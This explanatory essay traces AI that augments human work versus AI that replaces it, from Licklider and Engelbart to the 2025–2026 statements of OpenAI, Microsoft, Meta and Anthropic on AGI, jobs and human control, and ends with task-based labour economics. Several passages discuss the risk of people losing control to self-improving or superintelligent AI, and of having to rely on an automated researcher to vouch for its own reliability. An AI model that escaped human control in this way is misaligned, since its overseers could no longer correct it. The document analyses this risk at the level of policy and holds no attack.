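# AI that helps people rather than replacing them, and the pursuit of general machine intelligence

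## The idea of AI that helps people, and three things it can mean

Many developers of artificial intelligence (AI) present their systems as helpers that make people better at their work and leave them in charge of it. Several of the same developers are also trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match or exceed people at most paid work. Both ambitions go back to the first decades of computing. For most of that time people could pursue both, because no machine came close enough to human ability to force a choice. Whether the two are still compatible depends a good deal on what "helping" means. People use the word for at least three different things, and a system can provide one while destroying another.

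### Partners, aids and replacements

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave the idea of AI that helps people its best-known early form in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). His model was the fig tree and the small insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot live without the fig, where its larva feeds. He wanted people and computers to work together as closely as that, and he thought no such partnership existed yet.

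The machines of the time fell short of this in two ways. Older machines only extended the human arm or eye, and the person supplied all the initiative. In some newer control systems, Licklider wrote, people were "there more to help than to be helped", because engineers had tried to automate everything, failed, and left human operators to do the rest.

Licklider based his case for partnership partly on a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating comparable figures, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that this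 was a sample of one, but it suggested that machines could take over most of the hours of technical work without doing the part he considered thought.

He therefore proposed a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations that nobody had programmed for. Computers would test the hypotheses against data, run simulations, plot the graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. He divided the work this way because computers were fast and accurate but bound to their programs, while people were slow and error-prone but flexible. Computers now do some of the work he assigned to people. For example, he expected people to remember that somebody had done relevant work around 1947 and which journals might have published it, but any search engine can now find this information.

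Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would in time outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he qualified even his prediction that people would set the goals, adding "at least in the early years". A study group working on the future needs of the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. From this he reckoned that there were about five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, but he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He conceded the distant future to machines partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, so the passage is weak evidence of his private beliefs. Still, the founding paper of the helping tradition describes the partnership as an interim of unknown length, which he hoped would be the most creative period in intellectual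 history.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later invented the computer mouse, measured success by what a person became able to do, whereas Licklider measured it by what the person and machine could think and process together. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) studied the individual together with their tools, concepts and methods, and asked how modern technology could give "direct aid to an individual" facing a complex situation. A condensed version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), defined augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complicated problem, understand it as far as they need to, and solve it. The first gains it listed were quicker and better comprehension, so a machine that gives a correct answer its user cannot follow supplies only part of what Engelbart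 wanted.

The Stanford AI researcher Nils Nilsson connected the rival ambition to jobs. In a 2005 article quoted in the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022), he wrote that if researchers achieved human-level AI, machines could take over "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". He contrasted this "strong AI" with "weak AI", which seeks to "build machines that help humans". He also proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test" that measures what fraction of ordinary human jobs machines can perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints his sample of jobs, which ranges from dishwasher and roofer's helper to paralegal and marriage counsellor.

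MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) points out that Nilsson loosened the test later in the same article. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.) Researchers need only ask whether they *could* automate a job, not whether anyone has, in part because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

In his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) clearly favoured the pursuit of human-level AI, and regretted that a concern for respectability had pushed some colleagues towards weak AI. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, rejected human-level AI as a goal because "human cognition is not in short supply". Nilsson replied that the number of humans makes no difference if they cost more than the machines. He expected the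 prospect of cheaper labour to sustain "a strong and irresistible urge" to build systems that do what people now do for pay, and scientific curiosity about the brain to add to that urge. His reply seems the better one on the economics, because Hayes and Ford's argument gives researchers a good reason to work on something else but doesn't matter to an employer comparing the cost of people and machines.

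### The vocabulary

Brynjolfsson replaces Nilsson's strong and weak AI with two terms that most of the later literature uses. In *automation*, a machine does a task that a person used to do. In *augmentation*, a machine makes a person better at a task, or able to do a new one, while the person still does part of it. A program that writes a whole lease automates drafting, while a program that flags a missing clause as a lawyer writes the lease augments the lawyer. The same software can often do both, so the terms describe a way of using a machine more than a kind of machine. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo similarly distinguishes delegating a task to a machine from using an "AI extender", such as a phone's navigation app, that works as part of the person's activity.

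Economists also classify technologies by how they affect the price of work. A *complement* makes human work worth more, and a *substitute* does the work instead of a person. A searchable archive of court judgments is a complement to an experienced lawyer, who can now give more advice in an hour, and a substitute for the clerk who used to fetch the volumes.

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own, using software or other tools. If someone asks it to contest a parking fine, it looks up the rules, writes a letter, sends it and deals with the reply. *Tool AI* would explain the rules or suggest a letter, and leave the person to act.

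AGI has several definitions. The one that bears most directly on work is in the 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) paraphrased this as a wish to make machines smarter than people, and OpenAI's own *Our vision for the future of AGI* similarly uses "generally smarter than humans". This shorter version leaves out both autonomy and work, so it no longer connects AGI to jobs.

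### What "outperform" implies

Under the Charter's definition, a machine is AGI only if it can outperform people at most paid work, so AGI could, by definition, replace people in most jobs. Replacement still isn't certain, because the definition covers what the systems can do but not how people use them, a gap also found in Nilsson's employment test.

Several things could explain that gap. A system might do better work than a person and still cost more. The word "most" excludes some work, and new kinds of work may appear. People may also refuse. Hernández-Orallo notes that customers already value a "human touch" in goods that machines can make, such as handmade delicatessen, and he expects that ethical and political decisions, more than technology, may determine what society reserves for humans.

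Another argument comes from economics. The Foresight Institute piece applies David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, provided that their abilities differ in proportion. Suppose that in one hour a machine can draft ten contracts or interview four witnesses, while a lawyer can draft one contract or interview two witnesses. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to conduct one interview it could draft two and a half contracts, whereas the lawyer could draft only half a contract in the time one interview takes them. A firm with a limited number of machines therefore gets more done if the machines draft and the lawyer interviews. The piece concludes that we should build machines whose strengths come in different proportions from ours, which is close to Licklider's point about dissimilar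 partners.

The law of comparative advantage gives her a role but does not guarantee her any particular wage. A machine can do an hour of her interviewing in half an hour. If the firm can rent as many machines as it likes at two dollars an hour, it has no reason to pay her more than one dollar an hour. The same piece quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who writes that technologists find it plausible that machines will eventually do almost all jobs for less than human subsistence wages. Comparative advantage would still hold in that world, but people could not live on what they earned.

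### Three meanings of helping

Suppose a lawyer runs a small practice with two junior colleagues. She decides how to conduct each case, the juniors do the research and drafting, and she corrects their drafts and appears in court. Then she buys an AI legal assistant that always does exactly what she asks and stops when she tells it to. Within a few months it is drafting every letter, contract and pleading, and she reads and signs the drafts. The juniors have nothing left to do, so she dismisses them both.

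Whether the assistant helped people or replaced them depends on what helping means. If it means *human direction*, that people decide what the system is to achieve and can stop it, then the assistant fully qualifies. It does less well if helping means *human participation*, that people carry out part of the work themselves, because three people used to do the work of the practice and now one person does a fraction of it. The third meaning is the *value of human work*, which is what people can earn by working and the bargaining power this gives them. The lawyer can take on more clients, so an hour of her time may be worth more, at least until her competitors buy the same assistant and fees come down. The juniors, however, spent years learning skills that now compete with a software subscription. The vendor who calls the assistant an aid to lawyers and the junior who calls it a replacement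 for lawyers are both right, because it has helped its user and replaced her staff.

There are other cases in which one of the three meanings holds and another does not. Licklider's leftover operators still participated, since the control system could not run without them, but they supplied little of its direction. If the law required a qualified lawyer's signature on every contract, lawyers might keep charging the same price for signing long after they had stopped contributing anything to the text.

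It therefore matters which meaning a promise refers to. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* names "deciding what is worth doing" as a key long-term role for people. That is a claim about direction, and it could come true even if few people earn a living by their work. It also doesn't specify which people decide. In the law practice, the assistant answers to the owner. The juniors, who could once have objected to a dishonest pleading or threatened to resign over it, no longer have any say in what the practice does.

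### When the aim is stable

An arrangement that helps people in all three senses today may stop doing so when the next model comes out. We call the aim of helping people *stable* if developers can keep making their systems more capable without helping people becoming slower, more expensive or worse than replacing them.

The lawyer's reading of the drafts shows how a role can fail this test. Suppose the first version of her assistant sometimes cites cases that do not exist. Her reading adds a day to each job, but it is worth the delay because she catches the false citations before a judge does. A later version makes fewer mistakes than she does. Her reading still adds a day that the client pays for, but her corrections now spoil about as many drafts as they improve. Clients in a hurry go to another firm, where nobody reads the drafts. From then on, she can keep her part in the work only if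 something other than speed, price and quality protects it, such as a court rule, an insurer's demand or a client who simply wants a human to read the drafts. Such protection may last a long time, but someone has to keep paying for her reading.

AI can fail to help people in one of these three senses without failing in the others. Direction looks the easiest to keep, since stating a goal takes minutes while drafting takes hours. But that advantage shrinks if an agent works through hundreds of steps overnight and has to wait for a person's approval at each one. Participation takes more time from the start. No single firm can preserve the value of human work on its own, because the price of a junior employee's time depends on what every other firm could use instead.

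Licklider's partnership fails the test by his own account. It depended on machines being bad at what people do well, and he expected that this might change, though he could not say when. The partnership would be stable enough for any practical purpose if it lasted 500 years, but if it lasted only ten, it could end early in a junior lawyer's career.

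## What AI companies say they are building

In 1960, Licklider could be vague about the end of his partnership between people and computers because nobody was about to build the machine that would end it. Today, OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and executives at Microsoft and Meta write that they expect superintelligence, AI that goes far beyond human performance, in the coming years. All three companies promise that people will stay in charge of these systems. Their statements about jobs are less settled, and those from Microsoft changed direction twice within a year.

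AI companies' statements mix aims with forecasts. An aim is something a company is trying to bring about and can drop, while a forecast is what an executive expects to happen, whoever brings it about. An executive who predicts that machines will take over office work, or that there will be plenty of jobs, has not promised to make that happen. The distinction is harder to draw when the executive's company sells the product that would make the forecast come true.

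### OpenAI from the Charter to the automated researcher

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, describes people mostly as beneficiaries of AGI. OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", and it says its primary duty is to humanity. It could keep these commitments in a world where machines did the work and people lived on the proceeds. The Charter doesn't promise that people will take part in the work or earn a living from it, and it covers human direction of AGI only through a general commitment to make AGI safe.

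OpenAI's charter includes an unusual commitment to stop competing with a rival project and help it instead, if the rival shares OpenAI's concern for safety and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. The commitment is meant to prevent a rushed race, but it would not stop AGI from being built, since OpenAI would help the rival build it.

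In an October 2025 livestream covered by TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the term AGI "hugely overloaded" and said the goal was a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He conceded that the company might fail completely at this goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, described a system that could run research projects on its own, with a less capable "research intern" to come by September 2026. Yet it also reports that, in the same presentation, both men said they wanted to make tools to help people shape the future, rather than an all-knowing intelligence.

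The new target is narrower than AGI and more explicit about work. It resembles Nilsson's employment test with only one occupation on the list, one in which OpenAI employs people. The idea also had a history at the company. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described a short-term plan for AI to help people evaluate and monitor complex models. Later, AI would move from checking outputs for researchers to contributing ideas, by helping to invent new methods of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

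Altman (2026) published a new statement, *Our principles*, on 26 April 2026. It lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Empowerment is the closest to the tradition of Licklider and Engelbart. Altman wants users to be able to "accomplish increasingly valuable tasks" with OpenAI's services, but this covers both using a service to do a task better and handing the task over to it.

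On prosperity, Altman expects that people with plenty of AI will find new ways to generate value. He adds that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can take part, which suggests he isn't counting on wages alone. Under adaptability, he reserves the right to change the principles, for example during a period when OpenAI would have to give up some empowerment for more resilience. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* treats the list as a justification of the company's business decisions. Altman gives some grounds for that reading, since he cites the belief in universal prosperity to explain why OpenAI buys so much computing power despite its comparatively small revenue.

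OpenAI uses the word AGI much less in its principles than in its Charter, but its aims have changed less than this suggests. In Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, the economics writer Noah Smith counted two uses in the principles against 12 in the Charter, and noted that OpenAI had also removed a clause about AGI from its agreement with Microsoft. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) likewise found less about AGI and more about power. However, Altman still wants to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible, and the Charter's definition of AGI still stands.

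### What the June plan rules out

On 8 June 2026, Altman and Pachocki published OpenAI's plan, *Built for broad benefit*. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," they wrote, because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They also listed the company's three main goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

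If helping means human participation, the sentence and the first goal are hard to reconcile. Altman and Pachocki soften the goal by saying they expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". In October 2025, Pachocki had described a system that ran projects by itself. But they also want the system to "increasingly automate the research process itself", and they state no limit on the share of the work it would automate.

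The value of human work doesn't reconcile the two aims either. Altman and Pachocki say everyone should have an opportunity for a "meaningful share" in the prosperity that AI creates. That share could be wages, a dividend or a government cheque, and only wages depend on someone wanting to buy a person's labour.

OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher is consistent with its statement about automation if people still direct the work. The researcher is supposed to stay "steerable, accountable, and connected to people", who still decide what is worth doing. As long as they do, OpenAI can automate the rest of a job without automating it entirely. The statement is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a company could automate all work except the choice of goals without contradicting it.

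Altman and Pachocki want an automated researcher to help with alignment as well as to speed up research. They argue that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need AI to test ideas and find mistakes if they are to solve it in time. They expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. On this argument, people have to hand over part of the research to keep control of its results. The argument is strong if people can easily check the machines' work on alignment. If they can't, they would depend on the automated researcher for evidence that it is reliable.

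Three months later, in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI described which work would remain with people. It announced that, by its own measurements, it had built the research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The AI researcher due in March 2028 is also to work "under human supervision". People at OpenAI still choose what to work on, judge which ideas deserve more effort, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system, although the company's agents now work more hours than its researchers.

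Those reserved decisions are of two kinds, which would be affected differently as the systems improve. Judging which ideas are promising is a skill, and if a machine becomes better at it, the human judge is like the lawyer whose corrections spoil as many drafts as they improve. Deciding whether to deploy a system is a matter of authority, like a client's authority to settle a case against advice. People can keep that authority even when a machine would decide better, provided they still understand what they are deciding well enough for the decision to be meaningful.

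OpenAI's September document also leaves open whether to proceed with *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. The company calls progress towards an aligned form of this important for its mission, but admits that it does not know how to get all the way there safely. It says that its reasons for automating research do not show that rapid self-improvement is desirable, and that whether to proceed should depend on human control and informed democratic choices.

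### A ceiling relative to people

None of the OpenAI documents up to September 2026 sets a limit on AI capability. In the autumn, the company's leaders began to talk about control more than anything else. In a post of 14 September, Altman wrote that AI progress could go very badly in two ways: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could end up with a single person or company. Both risks concern who is in control, and he did not include a world with hardly any paid work.

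On 2 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that there "should not be a handoff to AI" and that AI must remain a tool built for people. According to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026), he also said that AI was now mostly smarter than the smartest scientists and could do "a lot of parts" of many white-collar jobs. He said he could hardly believe that the commitment to human control set OpenAI apart from other AI companies. However, Microsoft's AI chief had made the same commitment a year earlier, and Meta's AI chief rejected a handover in nearly the same words within three weeks of Altman's remarks.

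Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also rejected the idea that control might pass to AI gradually, as Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports. Altman said he did not want to be a Labrador, meaning a pet that may live well but makes no important decisions. He wanted people to keep deciding and inventing things for themselves. This remark goes further than most of OpenAI's formal documents because people who invent things take part in the work as well as direct it.

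In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman argue that the wish to empower people is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) sets out the two principles they propose: the limit should move as confidence in safety techniques grows, and developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. They want a limit as well as safeguards because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up control by building it.

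For the thresholds, they favour *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI regards the measure as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity is good for comparing models, but using it to set a limit relative to people would require a way to place people on the same scale. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. In the post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he added that the limit could also rise as human capabilities grow.

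The proposal would protect human direction more than jobs. It concerns superintelligence, so the limit would apply somewhere above human level, and AGI as the Charter defines it could fall below that limit. A system slightly more able than people could stay within the limit and still do most of their paid work.

### Microsoft's limits and its forecast

Microsoft had proposed different limits a year earlier, when Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence" on 6 November 2025. He described AGI as the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond it. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wanted systems that address particular problems, tend to stay within one domain, and have real restrictions on their autonomy. They would "support and grow human roles, not take them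 away". In *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, on the team's page, Suleyman (2025) promised AI that amplifies human potential rather than replacing it.

These promises are broader than OpenAI's because they cover human roles as well as human control. But Suleyman's reason for staying within one domain is control. He argues that every laboratory and government would have to contain and align a general system that keeps improving itself, all at the same time and for ever, and he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how that could work. A set of specialised systems poses a milder version of the problem.

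Specialisation does much less for the people who work in the domain. Suleyman's leading example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO scored 85 per cent on the Case Challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series of very difficult cases, while human doctors scored about 20 per cent at most and ordered more expensive tests. He presents the system as extra support that clinicians would welcome, and perhaps they would, but on cases like these a doctor who overruled it would usually make the diagnosis worse. The system's inability to take over accountancy doesn't protect diagnosticians. A set of such systems, one for each profession, could replace as many people as a single general system would.

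Suleyman also admitted that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely than a version with his limits. He called this a "collective action problem" and thought that solving it would take coordination among companies and governments. In the terms of the stability test, he expected the restrained version to be slower than its rivals, and one company could not remove that disadvantage alone.

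Three months later, in a February 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, he made a forecast that is hard to reconcile with any of this. He predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* reports him as saying that AI would fully automate most tasks for lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people who work at a computer within 12 to 18 months. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

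News outlets exaggerated the forecast. The headline of *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) referred to "all white-collar work", and TechSpot's *AI could wipe out most white collar jobs* presented a forecast about tasks as one about jobs. A machine can do most of the tasks in a job and leave a person the rest, which may be the valuable part. Suleyman could therefore say that both his statements were true, if by a growing human role he meant that a lawyer would direct more work and do less of it. He would then mean the same thing by helping as OpenAI does.

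This was probably also more than a forecast, since Microsoft plans to sell the automation. In the same interview he spoke of "professional-grade AGI", able to do almost everything a human professional does, and said Microsoft expected it to win a large share of the business market. Such a product would not be confined to one domain. He also told the newspaper that his core mission was superintelligence and that organisations everywhere would be able to design an AI to suit their requirements.

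By June, Suleyman had retreated from his earlier prediction. He now said that AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*). Meanwhile, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was pressing businesses to treat AI agents like employees. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) described Suleyman as the latest of several AI leaders to soften their predictions of job losses.

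On 6 October Suleyman publicised an estimate by the Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will replace only about 5 per cent of what people do over the next decade. It came from the first issue of *The Humanist Review*, a magazine that Microsoft AI publishes. Rediff's *'AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade'* makes clear that Suleyman was outlining Acemoglu's view, so he may not hold it himself. But he passed it on with approval, along with Acemoglu's advice to build AI that makes people better at their jobs. He also cited Acemoglu's estimate that AI could add roughly 1.5 per cent to GDP over ten years. In his November essay he had cited Nadella's ambition to raise the growth of the world economy to 10 per cent.

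In the October post, he also made an argument of his own, that even 99 per cent accuracy is not enough for full automation because "the last 1% is the hard part", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Will AI Take Your Job?* (2026). If a system gets 99 of every 100 tax returns right but can't tell which one is wrong, somebody still has to check all 100. This is a good reason to expect accountants to be busy for some time. But the argument, like Licklider's, bases the human role on the machine's remaining errors, which Suleyman's own team is working to remove.

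He also wrote that artificial and human intelligence are fundamentally different and that people should ultimately pair them. If the difference is permanent, that argument would hold even for a machine that made no mistakes. Punto Informatico's *Solo il 5% di noi perderà il lavoro per colpa dell'AI* (2026) was skeptical of the new figure, noting that Suleyman had repeatedly revised his forecast and that the field moves too fast for anyone to see ten years ahead. It also mentions ten guidelines that Microsoft had recently adopted against the dangers of uncontrolled AI development.

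### Meta's two letters

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, kept to one theme but expanded on it greatly between his letters of July 2025 and August 2026. In *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he proposed giving everyone an AI that knows them well and helps them reach their goals. He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he wrote, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work" and leave humanity to live on a dole. The letter is almost entirely about who directs superintelligence. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting, but he made no forecast about employment.

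The second letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, appeared on 10 August 2026 and is many times longer than the first. Zuckerberg now writes that the greatest contribution of superintelligence will be "invention, not automation", and he predicts that employment will increase over time. He imagines one-person studios that design toys or furniture, and "personal biologists" who formulate treatments for individual patients. One of his reasons for optimism is that computing power will always be scarce enough to have better uses than replacing workers.

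His forecast depends on whether people's abilities grow as fast as automation does. He expects a much harder transition if the laboratories that concentrate on automating knowledge work take the lead, so the good outcome in his forecast is the one in which Meta's approach wins. He also accepts that companies will shrink, but expects there to be more of them. If the average company went from 100 people to 10, the economy would need more than ten times as many companies for employment to rise.

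Zuckerberg's family examples show what he means by helping. His daughter likes to bake, so each weekend his agent plans a recipe for the two of them, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions while they bake. The agent could presumably order a cake instead, but they enjoy baking, so even a better agent would have no reason to do it for them. This reason for keeping people involved applies to hobbies but not necessarily to paid work, where an employer may only want the cake finished on time.

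In a contrasting example, Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer. He may well be right about justice. Every client would direct their own lawyer and have more power to pursue their own goals. But personal AI can empower people as customers while competing with them as workers. Zuckerberg's example leaves out human lawyers, whose skills would no longer be scarce. A superintelligent lawyer for everyone is about as complete a substitute for them as anyone could design.

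Even Meta's promise of human direction is partial. Zuckerberg argues that a laboratory will fall behind if it refuses to let AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself. He accepts that such a system is, by definition, advancing its own goals. As a safeguard, he says people must direct the "significant majority" of intelligence, while the self-improving systems get enough computing power to keep Meta competitive.

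This safeguard could fail if a self-improving system became much more efficient than people's agents. Zuckerberg mentions the possibility that such a system might learn to extract 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of power. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and gives ten to a self-improving system and 90 to people's agents. If the system becomes 100 times as efficient, its ten units do the work of 1,000, while the agents' 90 still do the work of 90. If the company gives the improvement to everyone's agents, their 90 units do the work of 9,000. A majority of the computing power therefore protects human direction only if the gains reach people quickly. Zuckerberg suggests sharing them when he says it is most dangerous for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He also expects several rival laboratories to check one another, and he has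 given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried by November. On the 22nd he wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a system 1,000 times more capable than they are in every field. He thought a future with more human agency was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path", and he repeated Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to devote the vast majority of their computing power to people and customers. He expected AI to vastly outperform the best people in nearly every field, and gave no figure for the point at which it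 would be too capable.

### Anthropic's warning

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is best known in this debate for a warning its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in May 2025. As Angelo recalls, Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. He presented this as a danger for society to prepare for. Smith thinks the company believes that progress towards AGI is inevitable and will eventually leave most people dependent on welfare, and that the responsible course is therefore to say so early and push for a stronger safety net.

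Zuckerberg writes that he cannot understand why anyone who believes AI will eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. The obvious answer is that they think AI is inevitable, and Noah Smith accepts in Noahpinion that Amodei's warning is perfectly reasonable for someone who believes that. But Smith suspects that most people see AI as something society chooses to build, and that to them Amodei seems to be making a threat. They have a point, because Anthropic's own work affects how soon its forecast comes true.

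### The promises side by side

The table below lists what each company promises in its own statements. It does not count predictions about jobs as promises, and it leaves out Suleyman's forecast to the *Financial Times*.

| Company | Stated end state | Human direction | Human participation | Value of human work | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028; a "personal AGI" for everyone | People set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy | People contribute judgement, taste and care; no minimum share of the work | An opportunity to share in prosperity; no promise about wages | Since November 2026, a proposed ceiling on superintelligence relative to people, which can rise |
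| Microsoft (Suleyman) | "Humanist superintelligence", mostly in single domains | Humanity stays "in the driving seat" | AI supports and grows human roles | Wider wealth; no promise about wages | Restrictions on autonomy and a preference for single domains |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | People direct the "significant majority" of intelligence | People invent and create with their agents | A prediction of more employment | Most computing power goes to people's goals; some goes to self-improvement |

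Human direction is the only one of the three that every company explicitly promises. It also costs developers the least to offer, because customers who direct an agent by giving it instructions still pay for its work.

### Publicity or a change of course

Smith thinks the friendlier talk about jobs is partly public relations. Polls showed Americans turning against AI, politicians had begun to discuss nationalising the laboratories, and the industry had in effect been telling people that it would put them and their descendants on welfare. OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Anthropic seemed to have overtaken it in revenue and valuation, and by offering to improve people's jobs, OpenAI could present itself as the kinder alternative.

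Smith's own evidence shows that publicity can't be the whole explanation, at least for Altman. In 2014 Altman warned of "a new idle class", and in 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero. By 2024 he said he had no fear that people would run out of things to do, and he repeated this in 2025. That change came well before the slump in AI's popularity that Smith describes in 2026. Publicity looks like a more likely explanation for Suleyman. In February 2026 he predicted the automation of most office tasks within 18 months, but by October he was mentioning with approval a figure of 5 per cent in a decade. It is hard to think of a discovery between those dates that could explain the change.

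Smith nevertheless welcomes the new message, because people who keep repeating it may come to believe it, or at least start asking how to make it true. He doubts that society can dictate, before a technology exists, that it will complement workers. But researchers choose what to attempt, and those who think of AI as a tool for people might drift towards applications that give people new abilities rather than copy what they already do.

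OpenAI's documents give this hope a little support. In October 2025, Pachocki described the planned system as an independent researcher. By June 2026, OpenAI was describing it as working in tandem with people, and by September as working under their supervision. But the deadline stayed at March 2028 and the research intern arrived on schedule, so the company may have changed the description more than the project. OpenAI has made sacrifices for safety and control, such as publishing its progress on perplexity despite the commercial sensitivity and pausing training in September, but it has made no comparable sacrifice to keep people's work valuable.

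A researcher who wants to build a tool would often build the same thing as one who wants to build a replacement. This is a further difficulty for Smith's mechanism, which relies on the two building different things. The designer of Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyer could sincerely think of it as a tool for clients and have no reason to make it less able to replace lawyers. Better evidence that the new words had redirected research would be a company rejecting a profitable system that does a job alone in favour of one that needs a skilled operator. The plans and letters that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta published between November 2025 and September 2026 describe no such decision.

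## When a tool raises the value of human work and when it lowers it

Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei make opposite predictions about jobs partly because they disagree about what the machines will do. But even people who agree about that could disagree about how workers will fare, because a machine that takes over part of a job can make the rest of the job worth more or less. Economists have worked out in some detail when each happens. Their results are fairly encouraging for tools that do some of the work, but much less so for machines that could do all of it.

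### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a set of tasks that firms can assign to people or machines. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and marketing, and most jobs combine several such tasks.

When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work, which is the *displacement effect*. The product also becomes cheaper to make, so the economy produces more, which raises demand for people in the tasks that machines can't do (the *productivity effect*). Technology also creates work that did not exist before, such as designing databases. If people do this new work better than machines, it brings them back into production, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *reinstatement effect*.

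In the simplest version of their model, tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, and machines do everything up to a point I. Workers' share of income is then N − I. If N is 10 and I is 9.4, workers get 60 per cent. Automation that moves I to 9.5 cuts their share to 50 per cent, and new tasks that then move N to 10.1 bring it back to 60 per cent.

Workers' total pay is their share multiplied by the value of everything produced. Suppose output starts at 100 and automation cuts workers' share from 60 to 50 per cent. Total pay rises from 60 to 65 if automation also raises output by 30 per cent, but falls to 55 if output rises by only 10 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", which replace people without saving much money. Their example is automated customer service, which displaced staff but which most people consider poor. The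 same machine can be so-so in one country but not in another, because it saves less where wages are lower.

American farming in the 19th century shows all three effects. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual labour, workers' share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent. But overall demand for labour rose as the economy shifted towards industry, which relied more on labour. New factory and clerical jobs helped to raise workers' share of industrial income from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890.

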